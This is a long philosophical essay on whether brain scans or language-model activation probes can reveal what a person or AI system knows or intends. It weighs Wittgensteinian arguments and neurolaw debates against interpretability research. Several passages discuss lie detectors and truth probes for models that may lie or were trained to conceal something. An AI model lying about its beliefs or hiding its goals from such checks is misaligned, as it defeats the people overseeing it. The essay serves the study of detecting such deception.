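# Can Internal Evidence Show What a System Knows or Intends?

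## What it means to ask whether internal evidence shows knowledge or intention

Internal evidence is evidence from inside a person or a machine, such as brain activity or the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. Neuroscientists, lawyers and AI researchers have all proposed using it to find out what a person or system knows or intends, especially when the person or system might not answer honestly. Whether it can do this depends on how good the measurements are and on what knowing and intending are, which philosophers have long debated.

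Two claims, one from criminal law and one from AI research, have almost the same form. In the legal case, a suspect denies ever having seen a crime scene. An examiner shows the suspect pictures or phrases, some from the crime and some not, and records the brain's response to each. If the response to the crime's details resembles the usual response to familiar things, the examiner reports that the suspect recognises those details. Nadelhoffer (2010), in *Neural Lie Detection, Criterial Change, and Ordinary Language*, calls this a neural familiarity test. A related technique looks for brain activity that laboratory studies have linked to deliberate deception.

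In the AI case, researchers study a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run true and false statements through the model, record the numbers it computes internally, and train a small classifier to use those numbers to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the classifier later marks one of the model's own answers as false, they may conclude that the model believes the answer is false and is therefore lying. An early study of this kind, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), described the task as extracting the model's "internal belief". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), think nobody should accept that phrase without further argument.

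AI researchers themselves make the comparison with brain scanning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would detect a model's tendencies to lie or deceive. He thinks questioning the model is a poor substitute, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. An examiner who doesn't want to rely on a suspect's denial has much the same motive.

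### The constitutive question and the evidential question

A fever is a body temperature above the normal range. A thermometer reading of 39°C is good evidence that a child has a fever, but the reading is not the fever itself. Children had fevers before anyone invented the thermometer, and a thermometer left on a radiator can show 39°C when no child is sick. What a fever is and how to find out whether a child has one are therefore separate questions.

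Knowledge and intention raise the same two questions. The constitutive question is what makes it true that a person or system knows or intends something. The evidential question is what gives us good reason to think so. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly distinguished criteria, which are part of a word's meaning, from symptoms, which experience has shown to accompany those criteria.

Much of the dispute over internal evidence comes from confusing the question of whether a pattern of brain activity is recognition with the question of whether it is evidence of recognition. Nurses use a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever without thinking that the reading is the fever. Some enthusiasts find a pattern that regularly accompanies recognition and start to speak as if it were the recognition. Some critics argue that recognition is not a pattern of brain activity, and conclude that the pattern cannot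 help anyone find out whether a suspect recognises a face. Neither conclusion follows without further argument.

Still, an answer to the evidential question usually assumes an answer to the constitutive one. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) faced this problem in *Did you lie?*, when they tested lie detectors for language models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A fair test therefore needs cases in which the model believes the opposite of what it states, and establishing that is already a kind of lie detection. For factual questions, they kept only those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of belief. For models they had trained to conceal something, they relied on the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. Researchers have to decide what counts as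 believing before they can interpret a detector's scores.

### Content, attitude and ability

Beliefs and intentions are about something, which philosophers call their content. When a "that" clause gives the content, as in "the belief that the bank is closed," they call the content a proposition, something that can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. A customer may believe that the bank is closed, while a robber wants it to be closed and the manager intends it to be closed. They have different attitudes to the same proposition, and will act differently.

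To say what someone believes or intends, then, one has to get both the content and the attitude right. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of how easily this can go wrong with an AI system. Researchers might establish that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active inside the system without knowing whether it represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Or they might find that it represents the proposition that lenders often deny loans to members of some group. The system could hold this as a belief about the world or as a goal, and only the goal would make it a danger to borrowers. Similarly, a brain response may show that a photograph of a room is familiar to the suspect in the scanner, but the suspect could have seen the room on the news, and recognizing a picture is not the same as knowing that a murder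 took place there.

Knowledge also requires more than belief, since a person can believe something false but cannot know it. On the standard philosophical view, as Williams and colleagues report it, a deceiver intends to cause a false belief, and a liar asserts something he or she does not believe. A machine that detects lies would therefore have to detect beliefs, or something that reliably goes with them.

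Attitudes can be active or standing. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although she is not thinking about France. Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional and contrasts it with an occurrent state, such as the judgement she makes when somebody asks her what the capital is. Most of what anyone knows is standing knowledge, so an examiner who wants to measure it generally has to activate it first. The familiarity test does this by showing the suspect pictures.

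The whole debate also involves a distinction between mechanisms and abilities. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interaction produces some result, and an ability is something a person or system can do. A pianist's ability to play a sonata depends on a mechanism of nerves, muscles and brain tissue, and she will lose the ability if enough of that mechanism fails. But we describe her ability in terms of notes, tempo and mistakes, and the mechanism in terms of neurons. Different mechanisms can also support the same ability. An abacus and a pocket calculator both allow a shopkeeper to add up a bill, though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

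The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson apply this distinction to knowledge. They hold that knowing is an ability of the whole person. According to Guerrero's review of their book *Minds, Brains, and Law*, they accept that this ability may require brain activity and deny only that the two are identical.

### What researchers record from a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) are the two methods that come up most often in the legal debate. EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltage changes that arise when many neurons are active together. It shows when a response occurs to within thousandths of a second, but only roughly where in the brain it occurs.

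An fMRI scanner locates activity much better, but it detects that activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Active neurons use oxygen, and blood flow to the area normally rises in response. Oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the difference a few seconds after the neurons become active. It measures this signal in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. The coloured patches on a published brain image usually mark voxels where the signal differed between two conditions, such as viewing familiar faces and viewing unfamiliar ones.

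So even a claim about brain activity, let alone knowledge, rests on an inference from a signal in the blood to the activity of neurons. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) tested part of that inference. They measured oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal while volunteers did tasks such as mental arithmetic and recalling events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. Some regions met higher demand by extracting more oxygen from an unchanged blood flow. The university's announcement was headlined *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025), which overstates the finding. The team measured oxygen use, which is itself a stand-in for the firing of neurons, and the figure covers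 only voxels whose signal changed significantly during these tasks.

### What researchers record from a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, recalculating every token's list at each layer using the lists for earlier tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which the numbers for "it" can come to carry information about "class". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models use some version of this design, which is called a transformer.

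The model's activations are the numbers it computes at these intermediate steps, afresh for every input. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer does its calculation, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Further training on sample conversations and human ratings then turns the model into a usable chatbot. Chalmers's distinction applies here. If a model has anything like an active judgement, it should be in the activations, and anything like a standing belief should be in the weights.

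A language model's activity is easier to measure than a brain's. A researcher with access to the model's weights can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as necessary, and doesn't have to account for blood flow as a neuroscientist might. Interpreting those measurements is harder. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares single neurons in a model to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they combine with others.

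Researchers have two main ways to work out what information a model's activations carry and what that information does. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from the activations. They can also make an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Subject-verb agreement shows how probing and intervention fit together. A model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe can test whether the model's activations carry the information that the subject is plural. If they do, researchers can erase that information and see whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb. If it does, they have evidence that the model was using the information. Without this second step, they know only that a classifier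 can find it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare such decoding to reading a word from the ripples made by throwing its letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might manage it, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. Neuroscientists also intervene, for example by stimulating a small area of the brain, but they have far less control.

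The classifier in the lying case is a truth probe, which researchers train to separate true statements from false ones. However, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes training data that fit another interpretation of such a probe equally well.

### Three claims under dispute

People who disagree about internal evidence tend to hold one of three views.

The strong claim is that one can read content directly off mechanism. Someone who finds the right state inside the head or the network has found what the person knows or the model believes, regardless of what the person says or the model outputs. Azaria and Mitchell's title suggests this view, as does the slogan "you are your brain", which Nadelhoffer quotes from the psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen. In its full form, the claim answers both questions at once: the inner state is the belief, so no further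 evidence is needed once the state has been identified. A person can want very reliable detectors without going that far. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors will one day support, with at least 95% probability, statements such as that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. This would require a dependable sign of belief, which need not be the belief itself.

On the moderate claim, mechanism is good evidence once researchers have tied it to behaviour. They first establish, by watching what people or models do, that an inner state accompanies a certain kind of behaviour or helps cause it. They can then use the state as evidence where the behaviour is missing or where they have reason to distrust it. Williams and colleagues reject the usual contrast between studying a model's behaviour and studying its insides, since researchers commonly work out what an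 internal component does by altering it and observing the effect on the output. The moderate claim leaves the constitutive question open. It fits the project that, as Chalmers recounts it, the philosopher David Lewis set himself in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Those facts include facts about Karl's brain as well as his movements. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, had allowed the interpreter only the facts about behaviour.

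The sceptical claim is that mechanism is the wrong place to look. Its best-known defenders in law are Pardo and Patterson, who argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Law and Neuroscience* (2010) that enthusiasts for brain evidence start from an implausible account of the mind. Their later book calls the idea that knowledge is "embedded" in particular areas of the brain "devoid of sense" (reprinted in Medical Xpress, 2013). On their view, whether the words "knows" and "lies" apply depends on what a person does, or is able and disposed to do, and behaviour takes precedence when it conflicts with a brain scan. Nadelhoffer, who disagrees with them, says that on their view looking for a lie in the brain would be like asking a dentist to find out whether a patient's tooth is smiling. Pardo and Patterson do not object to neuroscience as such, and they allow that certain brain states may be necessary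 for mental activities.

Some philosophers of AI also think evidence about mechanism is unnecessary, but for a different reason, and they attribute mental states more readily. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as described in Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. On their account, answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone with good grounds for saying that a model answered a question also has good grounds for saying that it has beliefs and intentions, without examining its activations.

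## The argument that knowing is an ability judged by standards of correctness

Pardo and Patterson's scepticism about brain evidence rests on an argument about what it is to know something. Most of the argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To know or understand something is to be able to do certain things.
2. To exercise that ability is to do those things correctly.
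3. A norm determines what counts as doing them correctly, and nothing that happens inside the person does.
4. So no inner state alone makes it true that someone knows or understands.

A girl who knows her seven times table can say what seven eights are and work out how many days there are in eight weeks. The right answer is 56 because of arithmetic, whatever goes on in her head. If every child in her class had a brain that produced the answer 54, they would all be wrong.

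The argument depends mainly on the premise that a norm determines correctness. Without it, someone could accept that knowing is an ability and still say that the ability is just a certain arrangement of the brain. A neuroscientist might predict from a complete description of the girl's brain that she will say "56". But the description would not include the fact that 56 is correct, and she would not know the table if her answers were not correct.

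### Wittgenstein's pupil

In sections 143 to 146 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a teacher who wants a pupil to write down the natural numbers in order. The teacher guides the pupil's hand at first, and then the pupil has to carry on alone. He might write the numbers at random, or make a regular mistake, such as copying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. If after some effort he continues the series correctly, meaning "as we do it", the teacher can say that he has mastered the system. One success in a hundred attempts would not be enough, but there is no definite number of terms that the pupil must write before the teacher can say this.

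Wittgenstein treats the way a pupil applies a formula as a criterion of whether he understands it. People can apply a formula in more than one way, so a pupil with the right formula in his head could still go on wrongly. This answers the natural objection that understanding must be a state behind the performance that produces the correct answers. Wittgenstein suspects that people who say this are thinking of the way a formula generates a series. Saul Kripke later turned Wittgenstein's observation about applying formulas into a general puzzle about whether any fact about a person settles which rule that person is following.

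In section 149, Wittgenstein writes that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of mind are thinking of the state of "a mental apparatus (perhaps of the brain)" that explains why someone can recite it. He objects that they should then have two separate criteria for this state, one of which would be knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. A watchmaker can apply both criteria to a watch by opening the case and looking at the hands. A teacher who says that a child knows the alphabet has usually only heard the child recite it.

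This is partly a complaint about missing evidence, and brain scanning could supply some of what was missing in Wittgenstein's day, so section 149 doesn't rule out finding the apparatus. But anyone who claims to have found it has to explain why that brain tissue has to do with the alphabet and not with, say, nursery rhymes. The explanation will have to mention what people with that tissue can recite. The premise that knowing is an ability comes from section 150, where Wittgenstein adds that the word "knows" is closely related to "can" and "is able to".

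Wittgenstein then considers a moment of sudden understanding. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, watching, says "Now I can go on!" The watcher might have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences between the terms are 4, 6, 8, 10. He might have thought only "I know that series", or simply continued it without any particular thought. None of these events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. In section 153, Wittgenstein asks why a process should be the understanding even if it took place in every case of understanding. The same question applies to any neural correlate of understanding that neuroscientists find.

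Wittgenstein's last example is reading, by which he means only turning print into speech, with or without understanding it. A beginner who is being taught to do this looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says that he is reading, but the trainer says that it was an accident. The beginner then gets word after word right, until the trainer agrees that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the beginner was already reading at that first word, because what changed was his behaviour and there is no doubt about what he did. With a machine that turned marks into sounds, he says, it would make sense to name the first word it read, which would be the first one after somebody had connected certain wires.

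In section 158, Wittgenstein considers the objection that we talk this way about people only because we know so little about their brains, and that if we knew more, we could look inside and see that the "reading connexion" had formed. He replies by asking how anyone knows that there must be such a connection. This is the weakest step in the sequence. He may be right that people were assuming a connection they had never observed, but that doesn't settle what they should say once they have observed one. If a particular change in the brain always came just before pupils began to read reliably, a trainer would have some reason to date the start of reading from that change, as he would with the machine. Wittgenstein allows that a definition could settle which word a pupil read first, for instance by counting the first of fifty correct words in a row. A definition that mentioned the brain could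 presumably settle it too, though it might change what we mean by "reading".

### Abilities and the things that make them possible

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made abilities central to his account of intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that a surgeon's skill shows in the movements of her hands, not in her reciting medical truths. He rejected the idea that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a rule and then applies it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required considering a further rule, nobody would ever get started. Ryle also distinguished skills from habits. A skilled person notices and corrects mistakes, and so has some grasp of the difference between doing the thing well and doing it badly.

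Ryle's surgeon could not operate without a brain, so an account of abilities has to explain the brain's role. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, does this by distinguishing an ability from its possessor, its exercise and its vehicle. The vehicle is the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise the ability. In his example, a car has the ability to slow down, slowing down is the exercise of that ability, and the brake mechanism is its vehicle. The brakes have a weight and a location, but the ability to slow down has neither.

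Kenny describes the mind as a capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, above all the mastery of a language. The human being possesses this capacity, and its vehicle is the brain and other parts of the nervous system. He thinks behaviourists and materialists make opposite mistakes. Behaviourists identify the mind with its exercise in behaviour, although a person can know the hymn "Adeste Fideles" for years without singing it. Materialists, as he uses the word, identify the mind with its vehicle. In *Abilities, Faculties, Powers, and Dispositions* (1989), Kenny warns against a third mistake, imagining the ability as a ghostly extra component alongside the physical ones.

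Kenny also quotes remarks in which Wittgenstein suggests that some mental abilities may have no physical vehicle at all. On this view, a man might recognise an old acquaintance even though nothing in his nervous system corresponds to the memory. Few people now would believe this, and the ability argument doesn't need it, because an ability can differ from its vehicle even if it always has one.

The example of the car also helps the defenders of brain evidence. A mechanic who finds that the brake pads have worn away can tell the owner, without a road test, that the car will not stop. Because he knows what brakes do, he can judge the car's ability to stop from the state of the vehicle, without confusing that ability with the brakes.

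### Pardo and Patterson's version

Pardo and Patterson (2011), in *Minds, Brains and Norms*, apply these ideas to neuroscientific accounts of rule-following, interpretation and knowledge. Suppose, as an example of rule-following, that a driver leaves the lane to avoid a fallen tree. The rule is to stay in lane, but the swerve doesn't show that the driver has failed to understand it. On an empty road, the same swerve would be bad driving. To judge whether the driver acted correctly, we need to know about the tree and what the rule requires when something blocks the road. The driver's brain no doubt responded to the tree, and a neuroscientist might be able to detect that response. But the response would not explain why a fallen tree excuses leaving the lane while a wish to see the view does not.

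Pardo and Patterson hold that to remember is to have kept some knowledge, and that being in a particular neurological state is not the criterion for having kept it. Suppose a witness says that the getaway car was blue when it was green. Processes in the witness's brain made it possible to recall anything about that afternoon, but they don't determine whether the witness recalls the car correctly, because that depends on the car's actual colour.

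Pardo and Patterson also argue from what it makes sense to say. As Guerrero reports, they point out that "I know X, and X is false" is nonsense, whereas "my brain is in state S, and X is false" makes sense. They conclude that knowing X cannot be the same as being in any particular brain state. They make a parallel argument about a robber who says "I intend to rob the bank tomorrow, and robbing the bank is impossible".

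In *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) thinks that arguments of this kind prove nothing about what knowledge is. He compares them with a mistake people could once have made about Venus, which they called Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning. To someone who didn't know that these were the same planet, "Hesperus is Hesperus" was obviously true and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" seemed false. In the same way, "knowing X" and "being in brain state S" might refer to one thing even though they seem different.

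Levy is right that an odd-sounding sentence is poor evidence about what a thing is. But there is a better argument for the example about knowledge, which is that nobody can know a falsehood. If the bank is open, a customer doesn't know that it is closed, and no scan of the customer's head will show whether the bank is open. Levy credits the philosophers Sarah Robins and Carl Craver with a version of this argument, that knowledge can't be a state of the brain because it is a relation between a person and the world.

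The example about intention is much weaker than the one about knowledge. "I intend to rob the bank, and robbing the bank is impossible" sounds absurd because the speaker is talking about himself. The same thing said about someone else may be true, since a man can intend to rob a bank that, unknown to him, closed down last week. But "She knows that the bank is closed, and it isn't" is a contradiction whoever says it. So the requirement that known things be true shows that a brain state isn't enough for knowledge, but shows nothing similar about intention or belief. Those are the attitudes a court most often has to establish, and the ones at issue when a witness lies.

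### Whether it is the person or the brain that knows

Pardo and Patterson combine the ability argument with a principle from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who hold that words such as "believes", "decides" and "remembers" apply to the whole animal and never to its brain. Bennett and Hacker call the mistake of applying them to the brain the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". The principle has roots in Wittgenstein and Aristotle, and Hacker calls his own approach in *Human Beings* Wittgensteinian and Aristotelian. Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. Aristotle thought it better to say that a human being learns or thinks than that the soul does.

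This principle is about who knows, not what makes it true that they know, so a person could accept either it or the ability argument without the other. Someone might agree that only people know things, but think that a person knows something entirely because of the state of his or her brain. Someone else might accept that a brain knows French, but think it does so only if the French it produces is correct. So even if "the brain knows" is bad English, brain states could still settle what a person knows.

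Daniel Dennett made a related distinction long before Bennett and Hacker. *Personal and sub-personal* (Hornsby, 2000) recounts that in 1969 Dennett separated the level at which we explain what people feel and do from the "sub-personal" level of brains and nervous systems. He said that the distinction was already implicit in Ryle and Wittgenstein. But in a later exchange with Bennett and Hacker, he defended using psychological words at the lower level too. He argued that crediting parts of the brain with simpler and weaker versions of what people do helps to explain how the whole person does it.

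Psychologists often work this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of working memory, the capacity to keep a telephone number in mind while dialling it. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided this capacity into separate functions, including a "phonological loop" that handles the sounds of words. Together these components explain how a person remembers a telephone number, though none of them remembers it in the way the person does.

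Levy offers a similar defence. He accepts that a little man looking at pictures inside the head would not explain sight, since the little man's sight would need explaining too. Pardo and Patterson raise this objection to the idea that brains store memories, arguing that people would have to remember how to find and interpret the stored record. Levy replies that the problem disappears if each component is simpler than the thing it helps to explain. Single neurons merely fire or don't fire. Circuits of neurons process states that have content, and larger systems built from these circuits have some recognisably psychological properties.

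On that basis he argues that part of a brain can literally make a decision. A decision, he says, resolves uncertainty about what to do, and to be uncertain is to be poised between open alternatives, with or without a feeling of doubt. A brain mechanism can be poised in this way, so when it settles on one alternative it has decided. This definition is incomplete, because a coin spinning on its edge is also poised between two outcomes and doesn't decide how to land. The obvious addition is that a decision guides what somebody then does, but that would make the account depend on the person again.

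Levy doesn't apply every psychological word so freely. He would not call the states of the early visual system beliefs, because although they represent the scene in front of the eyes and can get it wrong, they don't respond to everything else the person knows, as beliefs do. An experiment could reveal this difference, whereas Bennett and Hacker's principle rules out the word whatever experiments show.

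The accusation of a fallacy can also be mistaken. Pardo and Patterson accuse the legal scholar John Mikhail, who thinks people have an unconscious "moral grammar" like the grammar of a language. Guerrero sees no reason to read Mikhail as saying that brains possess moral knowledge. Mikhail's theory requires only unconscious computation that leads people to judge in line with certain rules, and it is compatible with the view that knowing is an ability of the whole person.

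### Whether science can identify an ability with its physical basis

Levy accepts Pardo and Patterson's view of the mind as a collection of abilities, but his main objection is that their conclusion does not follow from it. Abilities, he says, are dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A vase is fragile because it tends to break when someone knocks it over, and the bonds between its molecules give it this tendency. People likewise have their mental abilities because of physical facts about them, which neuroscientists can study. Levy thinks neuroscientists can then identify the abilities with those facts. We may learn that a vase is fragile by watching it break, but its fragility does not consist in its breaking.

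Other philosophers dispute the step from abilities to dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether abilities are dispositions, or at least depend on them. Barbara Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that the dispositional account of abilities is inadequate. Even if Levy is right that abilities are dispositions, mental states would have to be identified with neural states case by case, since the same disposition can have different physical bases, as when a biscuit and a vase are both fragile. This is consistent with Levy's claim, which is only that some particular mental states may be identifiable with particular neural states.

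The bigger difficulty is that a vase can't break incorrectly, whereas a pupil can add incorrectly. When asked for seven plus five, one pupil tends to answer "12" and another tends to answer "13". A neuroscientist might discover the physical basis of both tendencies in equal detail, but would need arithmetic as well as neuroscience to tell that only the first pupil can add. To this extent, the premise about norms survives Levy's objection.

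The ability argument survives, but in a weaker form. Given the rules of arithmetic and ordinary surroundings, the state of the first pupil's brain is enough to make it true that he can add. That state was insufficient "alone" only because it didn't include the standard by which we judge his answers. Teachers, judges and scientists usually know the relevant standard already. At a trial, for example, nobody disputes what it would be to remember the colour of a car correctly. The argument therefore rules out reading knowledge off a brain without a standard, but someone who has the standard might still be able to learn from a brain whether a person meets it.

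A defender of Wittgenstein could answer that the physical basis can't even determine which standard applies, since the pupil who says "13" might be following some unfamiliar rule perfectly. This is Kripke's problem, and the claim needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the observation that arithmetic is not in the brain.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

The premise that knowing is an ability fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Knowing how to swim seems to be something like being able to swim, but knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems at first to be a matter of having the right information. Defenders of the premise reply that this too is an ability, because someone who knows the fact can answer questions about it, correct other people's mistakes and choose the right train to the capital.

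In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued instead that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know that some particular way of swimming is a way one could swim oneself. They add that one must think of this way practically, as something to do, since a person could learn the method from a film without knowing how to swim. The theory accounts well for cases in which someone has the knowledge without the ability. A pianist who has broken both arms still knows how to play, although she can't, and a ski instructor may know how to do a jump that he is no longer fit enough to perform. Patients who are conscious but unable to move are an extreme case of the same difficulty for the view that knowing is an ability.

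Whether knowledge of how to act is simply an ability or disposition remains unsettled. *Knowing How* (Bengson and Moffett, 2012), a collection of fifteen essays on the subject, lists this among the questions that still need an answer. A defender of Ryle can say that the pianist has kept the ability and lost only the opportunity to exercise it. But the defender must then admit that she has an ability she can't currently show by playing, and her doctors might reasonably look for other evidence of it.

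If Stanley and Williamson are right, the ability argument loses its opening premise. Its conclusion about knowledge still stands, because knowing that something is so requires that it be so, and the state of a person's brain doesn't guarantee that. But the inner state now leaves out a fact about the world, such as the colour of the car, rather than a standard of performance. This new reason, like the argument from "I know X, and X is false", doesn't extend to belief or intention, because people can believe what is false and intend what will never happen.

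Adam Bricker's *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* addresses the same premise using evidence from neuroscience and experimental philosophy. Most philosophers, he says, think of knowing as a state of belief with some further features that are not mental, such as the belief's being true. He cites findings that the brain often treats knowledge as a mental state in its own right. He acknowledges that some readers will want to separate how we judge that people know things from what knowledge is. They have good reason to, because evidence about how an observer's brain represents someone else's knowledge is primarily evidence about the observer.

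### How far the enabling mechanism counts as evidence

Robins and Craver, whom the journal *Neuroethics* invited to comment on Pardo and Patterson's 2011 article, agree that understanding a person takes more than understanding a brain, but deny that this makes neuroscience irrelevant to law. If certain mechanisms enable people to remember or speak, facts about those mechanisms can be evidence of what a particular person is able to do. Only research can show how good that evidence is.

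Medicine has long relied on such evidence. In 1953 surgeons treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Afterwards he could not retain new memories of events for more than a few minutes, but he could still learn new manual skills. Researchers had to test his behaviour to establish this, but doctors then had reason to expect a similar loss in any patient with similar damage, even before testing them. Behaviour often doesn't show whether someone who fails to do something is unable to do it or merely not doing it, and knowledge of the damage can settle the question.

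Levy, citing Robins and Craver, concludes that brain-based lie detection could be reliable even if Pardo and Patterson were right about every conceptual question. He says it requires only that neural states play an essential role in realising psychological states, which nobody disputes. That requirement is too weak, because the whole brain and its oxygen supply play an essential role in everything a person thinks. A lie detector needs a measurable difference in the brain between lying and telling the truth, in the particular person and circumstances being tested. Robins and Craver want researchers to investigate empirically whether such a difference exists.

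Pardo and Patterson accept brain activity as inductive evidence, which Wittgenstein would have called a symptom. According to Levy, they allow that neuroscience might provide evidence that a defendant lacked control over an action and, more speculatively, that a witness is probably trying to deceive the court. Pardo (2010) replies to the four commentators on behalf of both men in *More on the Conceptual and the Empirical*. He acknowledges many of their criticisms and maintains that these confirm the original arguments in several important respects. Levy agrees that, with few exceptions such as some brain injuries, neuroscientific findings are not yet reliable enough for the courtroom.

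Levy thinks that much still depends on whether knowledge is a brain state. If it is, he suggests, a scan could demonstrate a guilty mind directly; otherwise, the scan is only indirect and highly defeasible evidence. But scans would be no more accurate if knowledge were a brain state. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, and a jeweller's test for gold can still give the wrong result. Similarly, a scan that mistook another brain state for knowledge would mislead a jury just as badly.

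The two sides differ most over what to do when behavioural and neuroscientific evidence conflict. Pardo and Patterson give precedence to behaviour because they take it to be the "measure" of a mental state, and they think neuroscience can provide only a "measurement" of that state. Levy holds that neither kind of evidence always takes priority. He would look for the account that best fits everything known about the person, and he expects the brain to be the better guide in some cases.

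## Whether a brain state could replace behaviour as the test of a mental state

Pardo and Patterson give behaviour precedence over brain scans because of a distinction in Wittgenstein's Blue Book, which he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934. Wittgenstein says that when someone asks how we know something is so, we sometimes answer with a criterion and sometimes with a symptom. If brain activity is only a symptom of lying, it seems a scan could never overrule what a witness plainly says and does. Critics reply that scientists have often turned symptoms into criteria and could do the same with brain activity.

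### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein's example is angina, by which he means a throat infection, not the heart condition. Suppose medical science defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says a man has angina because she found the bacillus in his blood is giving the criterion, since "anyone with this bacillus has angina" merely states the definition. If she says it because his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom. Experience has taught doctors that inflamed throats and the bacillus go together, but "anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis and may be false.

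Wittgenstein then admits that most people, if asked which sign is the criterion and which the symptom, could answer only by deciding arbitrarily. Doctors use the names of diseases without deciding, and he doesn't think this need be a fault, because we seldom use words according to strict rules. He adds that we can easily be persuaded to define a word by what used to be a symptom. So anyone who says behaviour is the criterion of lying, and that brain activity could never be, is claiming that "lying" has a more definite meaning than Wittgenstein thought "angina" had.

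The example is also awkward for Pardo and Patterson because the criterion is hidden in the man's blood, while anyone who looks down his throat can see the symptom. The distinction between criteria and symptoms therefore doesn't itself favour outward signs, and Wittgenstein needs a separate reason for treating behaviour as the criterion of a mental state. His reason is how we learn the words. Adults teach a child what "toothache" means by pointing out people who are holding their cheeks. If someone asks why holding one's cheek should count as a sign of toothache, we soon run out of reasons and can only say that this is how we use the word.

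Such criteria are defeasible, which means that they give good grounds for a conclusion that further facts can overturn. In Nadelhoffer's example, we have grounds for saying that someone who is writhing and moaning is in pain, but we withdraw the claim if we learn that we are watching a rehearsal. Kenny similarly says that behaviour is only evidence of mental life, though it counts as evidence because of what words for mental states mean.

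The philosopher John Searle accuses Bennett and Hacker, who follow Wittgenstein, of confusing the criteria for applying a mental word with the mental state itself. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, defends them by pointing out that they expressly allow an animal to be in pain without showing it, or to behave as if in pain without being in pain. Someone can also recite the alphabet silently, without any behaviour.

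Nadelhoffer turns this defence into a better objection. Pardo and Patterson also accept that people can have knowledge without showing it and can seem to show it without having it. If behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge, he asks, why should it alone determine what we can sensibly say about knowledge? They can reply that the meaning of "knowledge" may make behaviour evidence of it, though not conclusive evidence. But something has to show when that evidence is misleading, and they need a reason why a brain scan couldn't do so.

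### Why brain activity seems to be only a symptom

Wittgenstein also imagines noticing that whenever people with toothache hold their cheeks, a red patch appears on the cheek. After that, he might say that someone has toothache on seeing the patch alone. If asked how he knew, he would have to explain that the patch had always accompanied the criteria by which he already recognised toothache. The patch is a symptom because its value as evidence comes from those criteria.

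A neuroscientist looking for the brain activity that accompanies lying must first tell liars from truthful people by other means. Research on intention also has to identify the mental state by other means first. In experiments published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues had volunteers report when they first became aware of wanting to move. Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, observes that such studies measure intention by self-report and already assume some understanding of what intentions are. Libet's volunteers usually called the experience "wanting" or an "urge", and an urge is not obviously an intention.

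This shows that brain activity starts out as a symptom, but not that it must remain one. Doctors also had to examine many sore throats before they could connect a bacillus with them, and the bacillus could then become the test for the illness.

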